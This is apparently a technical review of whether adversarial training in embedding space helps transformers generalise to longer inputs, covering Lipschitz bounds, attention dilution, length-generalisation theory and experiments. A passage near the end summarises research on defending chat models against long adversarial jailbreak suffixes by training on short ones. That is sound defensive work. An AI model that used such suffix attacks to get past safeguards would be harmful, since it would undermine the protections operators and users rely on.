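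A model can also generalise to longer inputs without being locally robust, as with a program that adds correctly only when it receives exact token embeddings. In a less extreme example, a language has two tokens, a and b, embedded as the numbers 0 and 1. A model treats any number above 0.001 as b and then applies the correct algorithm, whatever the length. It answers every text correctly, but a shift of just over 0.001 turns an a into a b. The threshold could be arbitrarily close to zero. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 would move it to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, which would make the model far more robust without changing its answer to any text, whatever its length.

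Real transformers may be closer to this second model than to a perfectly robust one. Golowich and colleagues note that transformers are known to fail on worst-case inputs, so they look for conditions under which a model generalises to longer inputs without having learned the true function exactly.

Parity, the task of deciding whether a text contains an odd number of b's, shows that local robustness requires little of a function. Changing any single token flips the answer, so no function of text is more sensitive than parity. Yet a model that applies a threshold of 0.5 and then counts correctly withstands any shift below 0.5 per token, at every length. This is possible because the perturbation budget covers only the empty space around each embedding, while the right answer changes only when one token becomes another. Transformers have also long failed to generalise to longer inputs on parity.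 *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) guarantees success only for a class of tasks that excludes it.

### Training on nearby distributions

Adversarial training also prepares a model for certain changes in the distribution of its inputs. If P is the training distribution, the average worst-case loss equals the loss on the worst distribution near P:

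E_P[ max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ] = max E_Q[ L(f(x), y) ] over all Q within ε of P

Here Q is within ε of P if we can turn P into Q by moving each input by at most ε and keeping its label. Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far inputs must move on average to turn one distribution into another. If this average is limited to 0.1, an adversary could move one text in ten by a distance of 1 and leave the rest alone. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* replaces the hard limit with a penalty on the distance moved, and proves that this procedure achieves moderate robustness when the loss is smooth.

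This result does not directly give a guarantee for every other distribution, such as one with longer texts. A text of 40 tokens and a text of 41 are points in different spaces, so ‖x − x′‖ is undefined for them. Padding every text to 100 slots with zero vectors puts them in the same space, but adding a token then changes one slot by the full norm of an embedding, which is 10 to 20 times the per-token budget that Elimadi used for GPT-2. A budget large enough to cover that change could also turn many tokens into other tokens.

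A second obstacle is that the adversary in the formula changes x but keeps the label y, whereas adding a digit to a number in a sum usually changes the answer. Fu and Wang's bound for adversarial suffixes avoids this problem only because the attack gets longer while the task stays the same size.

A natural way to compare texts of different lengths is to treat each text as a distribution of vectors and measure the Wasserstein distance between them, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* does (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024). This works because, without position information, attention in which every token can attend to every other depends only on the proportions of the different vectors in the input. For example, "aab" and "aabaab" give the same output for each a and each b. A long text can therefore be close to a short one. For a task where only the proportions matter, such as deciding whether a's outnumber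 b's, stability under small changes in this distance would help with longer inputs.

This approach doesn't help with parity, copying or addition, which depend on exact counts or on order. Even where it applies, the known guarantee is extremely weak. Castin and colleagues' bound for this distance contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the attention logits, and with the values they measured in pretrained BERT and GPT-2 it exceeds 10⁸⁶.

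### How sensitivity changes with length

How robustness changes with input length depends on the perturbation budget. For example, a classifier might average n token embeddings and take the dot product of the average with weights w. Under a per-token budget of ε, the worst attack moves every embedding by ε against w. The average also moves by ε, so the score falls by ε‖w‖ at any length. Under a whole-sequence budget of ε, the worst attack moves each embedding by only ε/√n, so the score falls by ε‖w‖/√n, which is a quarter as much when the input is sixteen times as long.

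Attention can cancel this protection. Suppose that all n tokens attend to the same token and copy its vector. Moving that token by ε moves all n outputs by ε, so the combined change has Euclidean length √n·ε. Castin and colleagues prove that this is close to the worst case, since the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer grows at most like √n when the token vectors have limited size. The limit is necessary, because Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the vectors can be arbitrarily large. In practice, normalisation layers keep the vectors within a fixed range.

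On real text the growth was slower. Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers in BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. The constant grew roughly as n^(1/4). Making an input 16 times longer, such as 96 tokens instead of 6, therefore makes a layer about twice as sensitive on real text and four times as sensitive in the worst case. Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception. Its constant could grow faster than √n, apparently because its token vectors also got larger in longer passages. For extremely long inputs, a different bound applies that doesn't depend on n.

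These constants describe the combined change in all n outputs, and a classifier that averages the outputs divides that change by √n. The table combines the two effects into the factor by which the upper bound on the change in the score grows or shrinks when the input is sixteen times as long.

| Growth of the layer's Lipschitz constant | Whole-sequence budget | Per-token budget |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1 |
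| n^(1/4), as on real text | 1/2 | 2 |
| √n, the worst case | 1 | 4 |

The same model can look more or less robust on longer inputs depending on how the experimenter sets the budget. The bounds in the last column are also loose. If every token copies the same token, only that token's shift affects the score, and the score changes by the same amount at any length.

A Lipschitz constant also gives a guaranteed radius of robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L and the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin m, no shift of Euclidean norm below m/(√2·L) can change the prediction. With m = 3 and L = 2, the radius is 1.06. If L doubles on longer inputs and the margin stays the same, the radius falls to 0.53. The guarantee applies to wrong predictions too, so a model that is very confident of a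 wrong total for a 100-digit addition can still have a large radius there.

The guarantees are not very informative for deep models. The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants (reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). If each of twelve attention layers became four times as sensitive, this product would grow by a factor of about 17 million, though real sensitivity is usually far below such products.

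Some robustness can nevertheless carry over to longer inputs. In the bound of Castin and colleagues, the factor that multiplies √n depends on the weight matrices and the size of the vectors. If training on short texts halves the norm of the value matrix, it therefore halves the bound at every length, although this doesn't make the answers more accurate.

### The best case for transfer

Robustness has the best chance of helping when longer inputs cause errors by diluting attention. Suppose that the logit of the one relevant token exceeds every other logit by a gap g. Among n tokens, it receives the weight

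a = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−g))

With a gap of g = 5, the weight is 0.89 at 20 tokens and 0.43 at 200. With g = 8, it is still 0.94 at 200. For a fixed minimum weight, the largest allowed n − 1 is proportional to e^g, so widening the gap by 1 multiplies the maximum length by about 2.7. Going from 40 tokens to 4,000 requires widening the gap by 4.6.

Adversarial training could widen the gap between the logits of relevant and irrelevant tokens because an attack narrows it. Let the logit of token j be u·xⱼ, where u is a fixed vector determined by the query. If the relevant and irrelevant embeddings lie a distance D apart in the direction of u, the gap is g = ‖u‖D. With a per-token budget of ε, the attacker can lower the relevant token's logit by ε‖u‖ and raise all the others by the same amount, which leaves a gap of g(1 − 2ε/D). Keeping a gap of 5 under attack therefore requires a larger gap on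 clean text, which the model can produce by making u longer.

The next table assumes that ordinary training stops once the relevant token gets a weight of 0.89 in a 20-token input without the attack, and that adversarial training stops once the token gets the same weight under the attack.

| Budget as a share of the distance D | Gap on clean text | Length at which the clean weight is still 0.89 |
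|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 5 | 20 |
| 5% | 5.6 | 34 |
| 10% | 6.25 | 67 |
| 25% | 10 | about 2,800 |

The gain depends heavily on the budget ε. For two GPT-2 embeddings of average norm at right angles, Elimadi's budgets are 3.5 to 7 per cent of the distance between them, which raises the tolerable length from 20 tokens to between 29 and 44. Any fixed budget below half the distance increases the tolerable length only by a constant factor, so the attention still becomes diluted at some length.

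Robustness can also help inside the network, because a longer text can change the input to a later layer only slightly, even though it is not a small shift of a shorter text at the network's input. The attention output is a mixture of the relevant token's value vector, with weight a, and the average of the other value vectors, with weight 1 − a. With g = 8, going from 20 tokens to 200 lowers a from 0.99 to 0.94. If the average of the other value vectors stays the same, the output moves by about 6 per cent of the distance between the two vectors. If the later layers still give the right answer after a shift of 10 per cent of that distance, the model can handle about 350 tokens. Adversarial training on hidden layers targets this stability more directly than adversarial training on embeddings does.

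Both arguments assume that dilution causes the errors on longer inputs, and that the extra tokens have logits no higher than those of the irrelevant tokens in training. The second assumption fails easily. If one added token matches the relevant token's logit, the relevant token's weight drops to about half or less, however far its logit is above the rest. In a longer addition problem, many of the new digits are identical to the relevant one and differ from it only in position, so a larger gap between embeddings doesn't help to find the right digit.

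Pretrained models may also have little need for wider logit gaps. Castin and colleagues estimate that token vectors of realistic size could produce gaps in the hundreds or more in BERT and GPT-2, although this estimate is for inputs built to produce them. A gap that large would make dilution negligible at any practical length. If a model's attention still becomes diluted, the cause is what the model learned rather than a limit on the size of its logits.

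### Why attention might spread instead

A model's attention can become more stable if the model widens the gap, so that it attends sharply to one token, or if it spreads its attention evenly. A small change in the gap changes the relevant token's weight, a, in proportion to a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. At 20 tokens, a(1 − a) is 0.10 for a gap of 5, 0.006 for a gap of 8, and 0.05 for no gap. Shortening u also reduces the effect of any embedding shift on the logits.

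If the answer depends on a single token, spreading attention discards information and raises the loss on the correct label, so training pushes the model towards a wide gap. This pressure is weaker with other tasks and other penalties. Many words in a film review indicate the same sentiment, and under a whole-sequence budget, averaging 16 such words reduces the worst-case change in the average to a quarter of that for one word. On its own, SMART's penalty on changes in the output is lowest for a model that ignores its input.

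Sharp attention can raise the Lipschitz constant. When n − 1 tokens attend to one token with weight a, moving that token by ε changes the combined output by about a·√(n − 1)·ε. Castin and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, with the same expression for a as in the gap calculation. The concentrated attention that preserves a relevant token's influence in a long text also lets a shift of that token affect all the others. Training that simply lowers the Lipschitz constant would discourage this concentration.

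The softmax shows that stability under small perturbations differs from stability under added length. Luo and colleagues give its exact Lipschitz constant as 1/2 for any number of logits, correcting an earlier value of 1. The limit on how much a small change in the logits can alter the attention weights is therefore the same for 2,000 tokens as for 20. Adding tokens still dilutes attention, even if the original logits stay the same. Finding out whether adversarial training sharpens or spreads attention requires measuring it in trained models.

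### Theories based on one program for all lengths

The main theories of length generalisation ask whether a single program solves the task at every length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues use RASP, a programming language whose operations match the steps of a transformer, and a restricted version of it called RASP-L. Their RASP-Generalization Conjecture lists three conditions under which a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs:

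1. One transformer can solve the task at all lengths.
2. The solution is a simple RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

They offer this as a way to predict behaviour and don't claim that the trained weights contain the program.

Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem about Limit Transformers, which are mathematical objects with one fixed set of weights for inputs of every length. A Limit Transformer's position vectors must repeat at regular intervals, and any other effect of position on attention must depend only on the distance between two tokens and vanish beyond a fixed distance.

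The theorem concerns an idealised learner that is given the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce these outputs exactly, it picks one that is close to the simplest, as measured by properties such as the number of layers, numerical precision and weight size. If a Limit Transformer can compute the task, the learner's choice is correct up to length n once n is large enough. The proof uses the fact that limited complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one fails at some length, so long enough training inputs rule them all out. Ahuja and Mansouri use the same reasoning for any finite set of models. Neither result gives a practical estimate of how long the training inputs have to be.

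No such Limit Transformer can copy arbitrary strings or add n-digit numbers. Huang and colleagues show that the second half of an input can receive only about C·log n bits from the first half, where C doesn't depend on n. Copying a random 1,000-bit string requires all 1,000 bits. The theorem covers models with absolute position encodings or none, so it doesn't conflict with the 100-digit additions of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, who used other encodings and a special input format.

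The theory predicted results well on 17 simple formal languages. Huang and colleagues looked for programs in C-RASP, a language based on counting tokens, because a Limit Transformer can carry out any C-RASP program. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on lengths up to 50 generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the other four, including the very simple task of checking whether the last symbol other than e is b. They chose the training settings by performance on lengths up to 100, so only the results on lengths of 101 to 150 test generalisation to lengths not used in that choice.

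Golowich and colleagues instead emphasise the number of earlier tokens on which each prediction depends. They prove length generalisation for an idealised form of attention when this number is fixed and the relevant tokens lie within a bounded distance of each other. The guarantee is loose, and they didn't try to tighten it. In a natural case where the relevant group is equally likely to appear anywhere, going from length 100 to 200 multiplies the best achievable error by up to 8 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is informative only when that error is almost zero.

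None of these theories requires robustness to embedding shifts. A correct program and a wrong one are equally robust if both first replace each vector with the nearest token embedding. Adversarial training can help eliminate a wrong program only if that program is harder to make robust than the correct one. This may be true of some shortcuts, but it doesn't follow from any of these theorems. A result of Ahuja and Mansouri requires a Lipschitz condition at all lengths, but that condition limits how much the output changes when the weights change and the text stays fixed.

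The theories also assume away dilution, the one problem that robustness might ease. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues allow infinite weights, so attention can settle on a single token at any length. Huang and colleagues multiply the attention logits by log n. The relevant token's weight is then 1/(1 + (n − 1)·n^(−g)), where g is the gap between its logit and the others before scaling. For g = 2, this weight rises from 0.95 at 20 tokens to 0.995 at 200. So if dilution is the problem, changing the attention formula can fix it at every length, whereas widening the gap only delays it until inputs are longer.

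The closest link between these theories and adversarial training is Huang and colleagues' measure of simplicity. It includes the norms of the attention and value matrices, which also appear in the Lipschitz bounds, so adversarial training might favour some of the same solutions. But the measure has another term, which discourages accidental attention between positions so far apart that they never occur together in training. Shifting the token embeddings of short texts never produces such pairs, so adversarial training does not directly discourage this error.

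## Experiments on synthetic tasks with longer inputs

A direct test of the hypothesis would be to train two transformers on short problems, one normally and one with embedding-space PGD, and compare their accuracy on longer problems of the same kind. No published experiment appears to have done this for addition, copying, parity or state tracking (following how something changes over a series of steps). The closest experiments shift other kinds of input, such as the coordinates of points on a map, and their results conflict on whether adversarial training helps with larger problems.

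### Adversarial training on small problems

*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024) comes closest to a direct test of whether adversarial training helps with longer inputs. It uses a transformer to plan a short route through a set of points, given as coordinates. Coordinates are continuous, like token embeddings, so an attack can use the gradient to move the points to where the planner does badly. The researchers trained on 100 points and tested on 200. The adversarially trained planner's routes were 2.67 per cent longer than the reference solutions, compared with 1.66 per cent for the ordinary planner.

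A version with three planners trained together reached 1.38 per cent. Having three planners may help on its own, but the comparison doesn't include three planners trained on unaltered points. The attack also took a single step with no small limit on how far a point could move. This meant the planner was trained on differently arranged maps rather than trained to be stable around each one, so the bad result doesn't rule out a benefit from smaller shifts.

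Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, got a more encouraging result with logical formulas. Their model, NeuroSAT, classifies formulas by whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. For example, "(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃)" is true whenever v₁ is true. Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in it is a literal. NeuroSAT is a graph network that passes messages between the clauses and the literals they contain.

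The attack changes the formula in ways that provably leave the correct answer unchanged. If the formula has a known solution, the attacker may add or remove literals as long as every clause keeps one that the solution makes true. If the formula has no solution, the attacker may add clauses or delete literals, which only makes the clauses harder to satisfy. PGD treats the presence of each literal as a number between 0 and 1, and the attacker samples an actual formula from the result. A single gradient step cut NeuroSAT's accuracy on satisfiable formulas to 26 per cent.

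Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, then for ten more epochs while attacking 5 per cent of the formulas. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SATLIB and UNI3SAT are external benchmarks.

| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
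| 50–100 variables | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| SATLIB | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| UNI3SAT | 86.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

The gain on unattacked formulas grew with their size, from 0.5 points at the training sizes to 2.6 points at 100 to 300 variables. The hypothesis predicts this growth, but the effect is small. The ordinary model's accuracy at 100 to 300 variables varied by about 1.5 points between training runs, and adversarial training worsened performance on SATLIB. The fine-tuned model also had 17 per cent more training than the ordinary one, and the comparison lacks a model fine-tuned on random changes.

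A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that one of the attacks lengthened the formulas by adding 25 per cent more clauses. Some of the gain on large formulas may therefore come from training on longer ones, and embedding-space PGD cannot lengthen its inputs. NeuroSAT also needs no position encoding, which is one of the main obstacles for transformers on longer text.

Geisler and colleagues found a way to lengthen routing problems, too, while still knowing the right answer. Inserting a new point Z between two neighbouring stops P and Q adds d(P,Z) + d(Z,Q) − d(P,Q) to the route, where d is distance. If inserting Z between any other pair of points would add more, the best new route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. They used this only to attack models that were already trained. The same idea would suit addition, since a program can compute the new total after an attacker inserts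 a digit.

The adversary in *Promoting Generalization for Exact Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation* (2023) also changes the problem itself. The method, AdaSolver, trains a policy to modify the training problems in ways that make a learned solver do badly. Solvers trained this way did better on problems five to ten times larger than those in training. These gains come from training on new problems rather than from making the solver stable under small changes to old ones.

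### Scoring the same models on longer and on perturbed inputs

*Tropical Attention* doesn't use adversarial training, but it tests the same models on both longer inputs and perturbed inputs. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on eleven algorithmic tasks with 8 input items, then tested them with 64 items, or 16 for the two graph tasks. For the perturbed inputs, they kept the length the same and altered each number with probability one half.

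The ordinary transformer often did well on one test and badly on the other. On the convex hull task, which asks which points lie on the outer boundary of a set, it scored 92 per cent on perturbed inputs and 45 per cent on longer ones. On the bin packing task, which asks how many bins a list of items will fill, its mean squared error was 0.24 on perturbed inputs (a typical miss of about half a bin) and 136.5 on longer ones (nearly 12 bins).

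The researchers then replaced the softmax. Tropical attention first takes logarithms of the inputs, and computes queries, keys and values using only addition and maximum. The score between two tokens depends on how unevenly their coordinates differ:

Sᵢⱼ = −[ max_c (qᵢ_c − kⱼ_c) − min_c (qᵢ_c − kⱼ_c) ]

where c runs over the coordinates. Each coordinate of the output is then the largest value of Sᵢⱼ + vⱼ over all tokens j, instead of a weighted average, and an exponential function converts it back to the original scale. Suppose the relevant token gives 5 and the others give 2. The output is 5 whether there are ten other tokens or a thousand, whereas a softmax average would drift towards 2. An added token matters only if it exceeds the maximum.

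The maximum is also stable under small shifts, since it moves by at most ε when every term moves by at most ε. This bound applies only to the middle of the layer, because the logarithm applied to the layer's inputs magnifies changes in small numbers. For example, moving an input from 0.001 to 0.002 changes its logarithm by 0.69.

The table gives percentage scores on the five classification tasks, first on longer inputs and then on perturbed ones. The adaptive softmax is an earlier method for keeping attention from spreading out as the input grows.

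| Task | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive softmax | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 45 / 92 | 49 / 93 | 95 / 98 |
| Finding the k-th smallest number | 3 / 18 | 17 / 22 | 68 / 50 |
| Connected parts of a graph | 40 / 22 | 52 / 31 | 71 / 25 |
| Does any subset reach the target sum? | 18 / 2 | 30 / 3 | 80 / 85 |
| Do any three numbers reach the target sum? | 81 / 60 | 80 / 62 | 82 / 66 |

Tropical attention beat ordinary softmax on both tests in all eleven tasks, though sometimes only slightly. The last row contains little information about longer inputs. With 64 numbers between −20 and 20, almost any target that isn't extreme is the sum of some three of them, so a model that always answered yes would be right roughly three times in four. On bin packing, the mean squared error on longer inputs fell only from 136.5 to 95.4, so the typical miss was still almost ten bins.

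These results fit the idea of a common cause. The researchers blame the softmax for both failures, since it spreads attention out over longer inputs and turns a small change δ in a logit into a factor of e^δ before the attention weights are normalised. Repairing it improved both scores. Adversarial training may not do the same, because it changes the model's weights and leaves the softmax in place. The two scores also don't always improve together. On bin packing, the adaptive softmax reduced the error on longer inputs from 136.5 to 129.8 but raised the error on perturbed inputs from 0.24 to 10.2.

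The perturbed inputs are a poor measure of local robustness. The researchers call them adversarial attacks, but the perturbations are random integers, not the result of a search for the most harmful changes. They are also large. In the subset-sum task, the original numbers are between −5 and 5 and the perturbations are between 10 and 30, which can easily change the right answer. The researchers say they computed the answers from the unaltered numbers in most tasks. If they also did this for the perturbed tests, a model that solved the altered problem correctly would be marked wrong, and a model that ignored unusually large numbers would score well.

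### Modular addition at a fixed length

Modular addition wraps around like a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 when the modulus is 12. Researchers have used PGD to attack the embeddings of models trained on this task, and they understand unusually well what these models compute. Trained networks represent each number as a set of angles, one for each frequency. With modulus 12, the number a gets the angle 360·k·a/12 degrees at frequency k, and the network adds numbers by adding their angles.

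*Attacking the Representation Manifold* predicts what an attack will look like from the frequencies a model uses. Successful PGD perturbations concentrate on those frequencies, and attacks restricted to them work about as well as unrestricted PGD. Attacks also transfer better between models that share more frequencies. Adversarial training makes the model use a broader range of frequencies.

On the clock, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart at frequency 1, so a modest rotation can turn a 9 into a 10. At frequency 5, the same two numbers are 150 degrees apart. A model that combines both frequencies is harder to fool because the attacker has to make both angles agree on the same wrong number.

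This finding complicates the claim that adversarial training produces simpler solutions. Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 used fewer internal features than the ordinary one, but the modular-addition model used more frequencies. Neither experiment included longer inputs. Modular addition of two numbers has a fixed input length, and a model could represent both numbers at every frequency without being able to add a third.

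Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later. Perturbing the inputs during training can shorten this delay, which is some evidence that perturbations help a model find the rule sooner. But the new examples are unseen pairs of numbers from the same range, so a model can get them all right without having learned anything about longer sums.

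### Data format, position encoding and related tasks

How researchers present the problem has a much larger effect on length generalisation. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models that generalised from 40-digit to 100-digit addition, 2.5 times the training length, but only with the right combination of data format and position encoding. The format can put the units digit first, so that the model works out each carry before it needs it. It can also include index hints, markers that show which digits belong together. These hints help the model find the right digits in a longer sum, which training against embedding shifts does not teach it to do.

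Even with the best format, Zhou, Alon and colleagues found large differences in accuracy on longer inputs between models that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training data. Accuracy at the training lengths did not vary in this way. A comparison of one ordinary and one adversarially trained model could therefore show a large difference in either direction by chance. *Tropical Attention* gives a single figure for each model and task, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences it reports is noise.

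Transformers can generalise to longer inputs on some tasks without special help. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that, on a counting task, transformers trained on sequences of length 60 or more were nearly perfect up to length 150, the longest tested. This fits their conjecture that transformers generalise when a short program solves the task at every length.

Training on a related task with longer inputs can also help. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studies whether models trained on several tasks together can transfer the ability to handle longer inputs from one task to another. For instance, a model might learn to mark where the carries occur in long additions, while training on complete additions only at shorter lengths. The tasks cover arithmetic, string manipulation and mazes. When transfer works, the model has trained on long inputs from a different task, whereas embedding-space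 PGD on short inputs includes no long inputs at all.

The scoring rule affects how large an improvement looks. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* trains on lengths below 20, tests on lengths up to 60, and counts a prediction as correct only if the whole output is right, including the token that ends it. If a model gets each token right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes 82 per cent of 20-token answers and 55 per cent of 60-token answers. Halving its error rate raises those figures to 90 and 74 per cent. Adversarial training could therefore appear to improve length generalisation greatly by making the model slightly more reliable at every token, without reducing the failures specific to length.

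Partial scores help to show why a model fails on longer inputs. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained transformers on simple string edits and classified their errors. The models often handled strings shorter than those in training but had great difficulty with longer ones. Many wrong answers began correctly but stopped too early. Stability under embedding shifts addresses errors that come from misreading the input, but not those that come from learning when to stop from the lengths in the training data. "Adversarial" in the title refers to the choice of difficult test strings, since the researchers did no adversarial training.

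### Dropout and weight decay

The best evidence that perturbations during training can help with longer inputs comes from dropout, a random perturbation. Dropout sets a fraction p of the numbers in a vector to zero during training and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found that dropout works much better when applied somewhere other than its usual place.

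A transformer normally applies dropout to the output of a layer, before the step that normalises the vectors for the next layer. The zeros and the rescaling increase the average squared size of the numbers, so normalisation shrinks the vector more in training than at test time. For a very wide layer, the average signal in training is smaller by a factor of

c = 1 / √(1 + κ·p/(1 − p))

where κ is the ratio of the mean square of the layer's output to that of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, c is about 0.91. The next layer thus learns from a signal that is 9 per cent weaker than the one it will receive in use. Applying dropout after normalisation removes this mismatch. A further variant also keeps the variance of the numbers the same.

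Vasylenko and colleagues took SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and restricted most of its layers to attend only to nearby tokens. They then trained it on another billion tokens without increasing the text length. Their tests include the needle test, in which the model must find a single fact hidden in a long text, and RULER, a broader set of synthetic long-text tasks. Scores in the table are out of 100, and the dropout rows use p = 0.3.

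| Further training | Needle, 8,000 tokens | Needle, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Dropout with variance kept the same | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

The method greatly improves accuracy beyond the training length but lowers it by 6 to 9 points at the training length, so testing only on familiar lengths would have missed the benefit. Likewise, the effects of adversarial training on ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to its effects on longer inputs.

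Copying strings gave a similar result, this time with Mamba2, a model that processes its input one token at a time and stores information from it in a fixed-size state. Mamba2 copied 33.1 per cent of strings of length 150 perfectly with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, and 42.7 per cent without it. Dropout after normalisation raised the figure to 61.5 per cent, and keeping the variance the same raised it to 68.9 per cent.

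Dropout is a much larger disturbance than the usual embedding attack. At p = 0.3, ordinary dropout typically moves a vector by about 65 per cent of its length (√(0.3/0.7)), while Elimadi's attack moves the embeddings by 5 to 10 per cent. Dropout also acts on every layer and removes numbers at random. Its success is therefore evidence that large random disturbances inside the network help, but only weak evidence about small worst-case shifts at the input. An experiment with embedding-space PGD would need a dropout control.

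The linear case doesn't show whether adversarial training would make longer inputs easier or harder for a transformer in these experiments. If it mainly shrank the transformer's weights, as it does in a linear model, one might expect it to make longer inputs harder, as weight decay did. But dropout also penalises large weights in a linear model, and here it made longer inputs easier.

Longer training can also lower scores on longer inputs. Vasylenko and colleagues trained transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of up to 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer texts during training. With weight decay, RULER scores on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 updates and then fell. Without weight decay, they peaked at 44,000 updates and later fell to almost half their maximum. An adversarially trained model that learned more slowly might therefore look better on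 longer inputs only because its scores had not yet started to fall.

The benefits of dropout may not extend to addition. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.2 made their models much worse at longer sums, so they used none. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of placing dropout before normalisation. This is plausible, but they ran their copying test on Mamba2, and in their needle test the usual placement still did better than no dropout at twice the training length. Addition also requires the model to align digits exactly, which may make it less tolerant of noise than finding a fact in a long text.

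### Noise that resembles longer inputs

Whether noise helps seems to depend on whether it resembles what longer inputs produce in the model. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago and Gu (2025) briefly continued training Mamba-2 from a random initial state instead of an empty one. Long texts drive the state to values that short texts never produce, and the random states were meant to expose the model to more of these values. The noise slightly improved length generalisation in a model with 370 million parameters, but not in models with 780 million and 1.3 billion.

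Buitrago and Gu think the random states were unrealistic, since they drew every number independently and the states a large model actually reaches have a very different structure. Vasylenko and colleagues did succeed with dropout on a Mamba2 model of 1.3 billion parameters, raising its needle score at 16,000 tokens from 0 to 100. Their noise affected the hidden vectors of every token, and so reached the state through the model's own calculations. They also trained for much longer than the 100 updates Buitrago and Gu used, so the kind of noise may not be the only reason for the different results.

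Embedding-space PGD falls somewhere between the two. The perturbed vectors pass through the model's own layers, which should produce more realistic internal states than independent noise does. But PGD chooses perturbations that raise the loss on a short input, and its objective does not favour the states that a long input would cause.

A regulariser can instead imitate a change of length directly. Vasylenko and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Du and colleagues that penalises differences between a model's output distributions at different sequence lengths. Some regularisers for graph networks similarly simulate a change in graph size during training. Like SMART, these methods penalise changes in the output, but they vary the size of the input instead of shifting it slightly. They suit tasks where the answer should stay much the same as the input grows. In addition problems, short and long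 inputs have different answers, so penalising any difference between them would penalise correct answers.

### Attention scaling and recurrence

Dropout doesn't remove the dilution of attention. Vasylenko and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 on texts of up to 8,000 tokens while scaling the attention logits by a multiplier that depends on the input and its length. They tested the models on tasks whose prompts contain many worked examples. With variance-preserving dropout alone, the score was 58.3 at 8,000 tokens and 68.0 at 512,000. Adding the multiplier raised these scores to 62.5 and 76.2, a gain of 4.2 points on the shorter inputs and 8.2 on the longer ones.

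Adversarial training might also reduce dilution by widening the gap between relevant and irrelevant logits. Researchers would need to compare it with the multiplier, which takes much less compute, and test whether adversarial training still helps when the multiplier is used.

Other errors come from too few computing steps. Tracking a state through 100 changes takes more work than tracking it through 20, but a standard transformer has the same number of layers for both. A recurrent or looped transformer can run its layers more times on a longer problem. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrence substantially improved length generalisation in state tracking, and that larger transformers of fixed depth did not achieve comparable gains. Increasing the number of loops at test time in proportion to the problem's length helped further.

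Recurrence worked only with suitable position information and a suitable representation of each operation, and performance still approached chance on much longer sequences. The strongest results relied on giving the model each operation as a single unit. Stability under embedding shifts would help a recurrent model if small errors built up from one loop to the next, because a loop that corrects small deviations can run longer before losing the state. Training against shifts in the recurrent state would target those errors more directly than training against shifts in the input embeddings.

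## Training on short attacks and defending against long ones

In one setting, adversarial training protects models on inputs longer than those they trained on: chat models trained to resist short adversarial suffixes also resist much longer ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theorem about a simplified transformer and experiments on chat models. According to the paper, the length of the training suffixes needs to grow only as the square root of the length of the attacker's suffixes. If attacks become four times as long, training suffixes twice as long are enough.

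### A suffix attack on in-context regression

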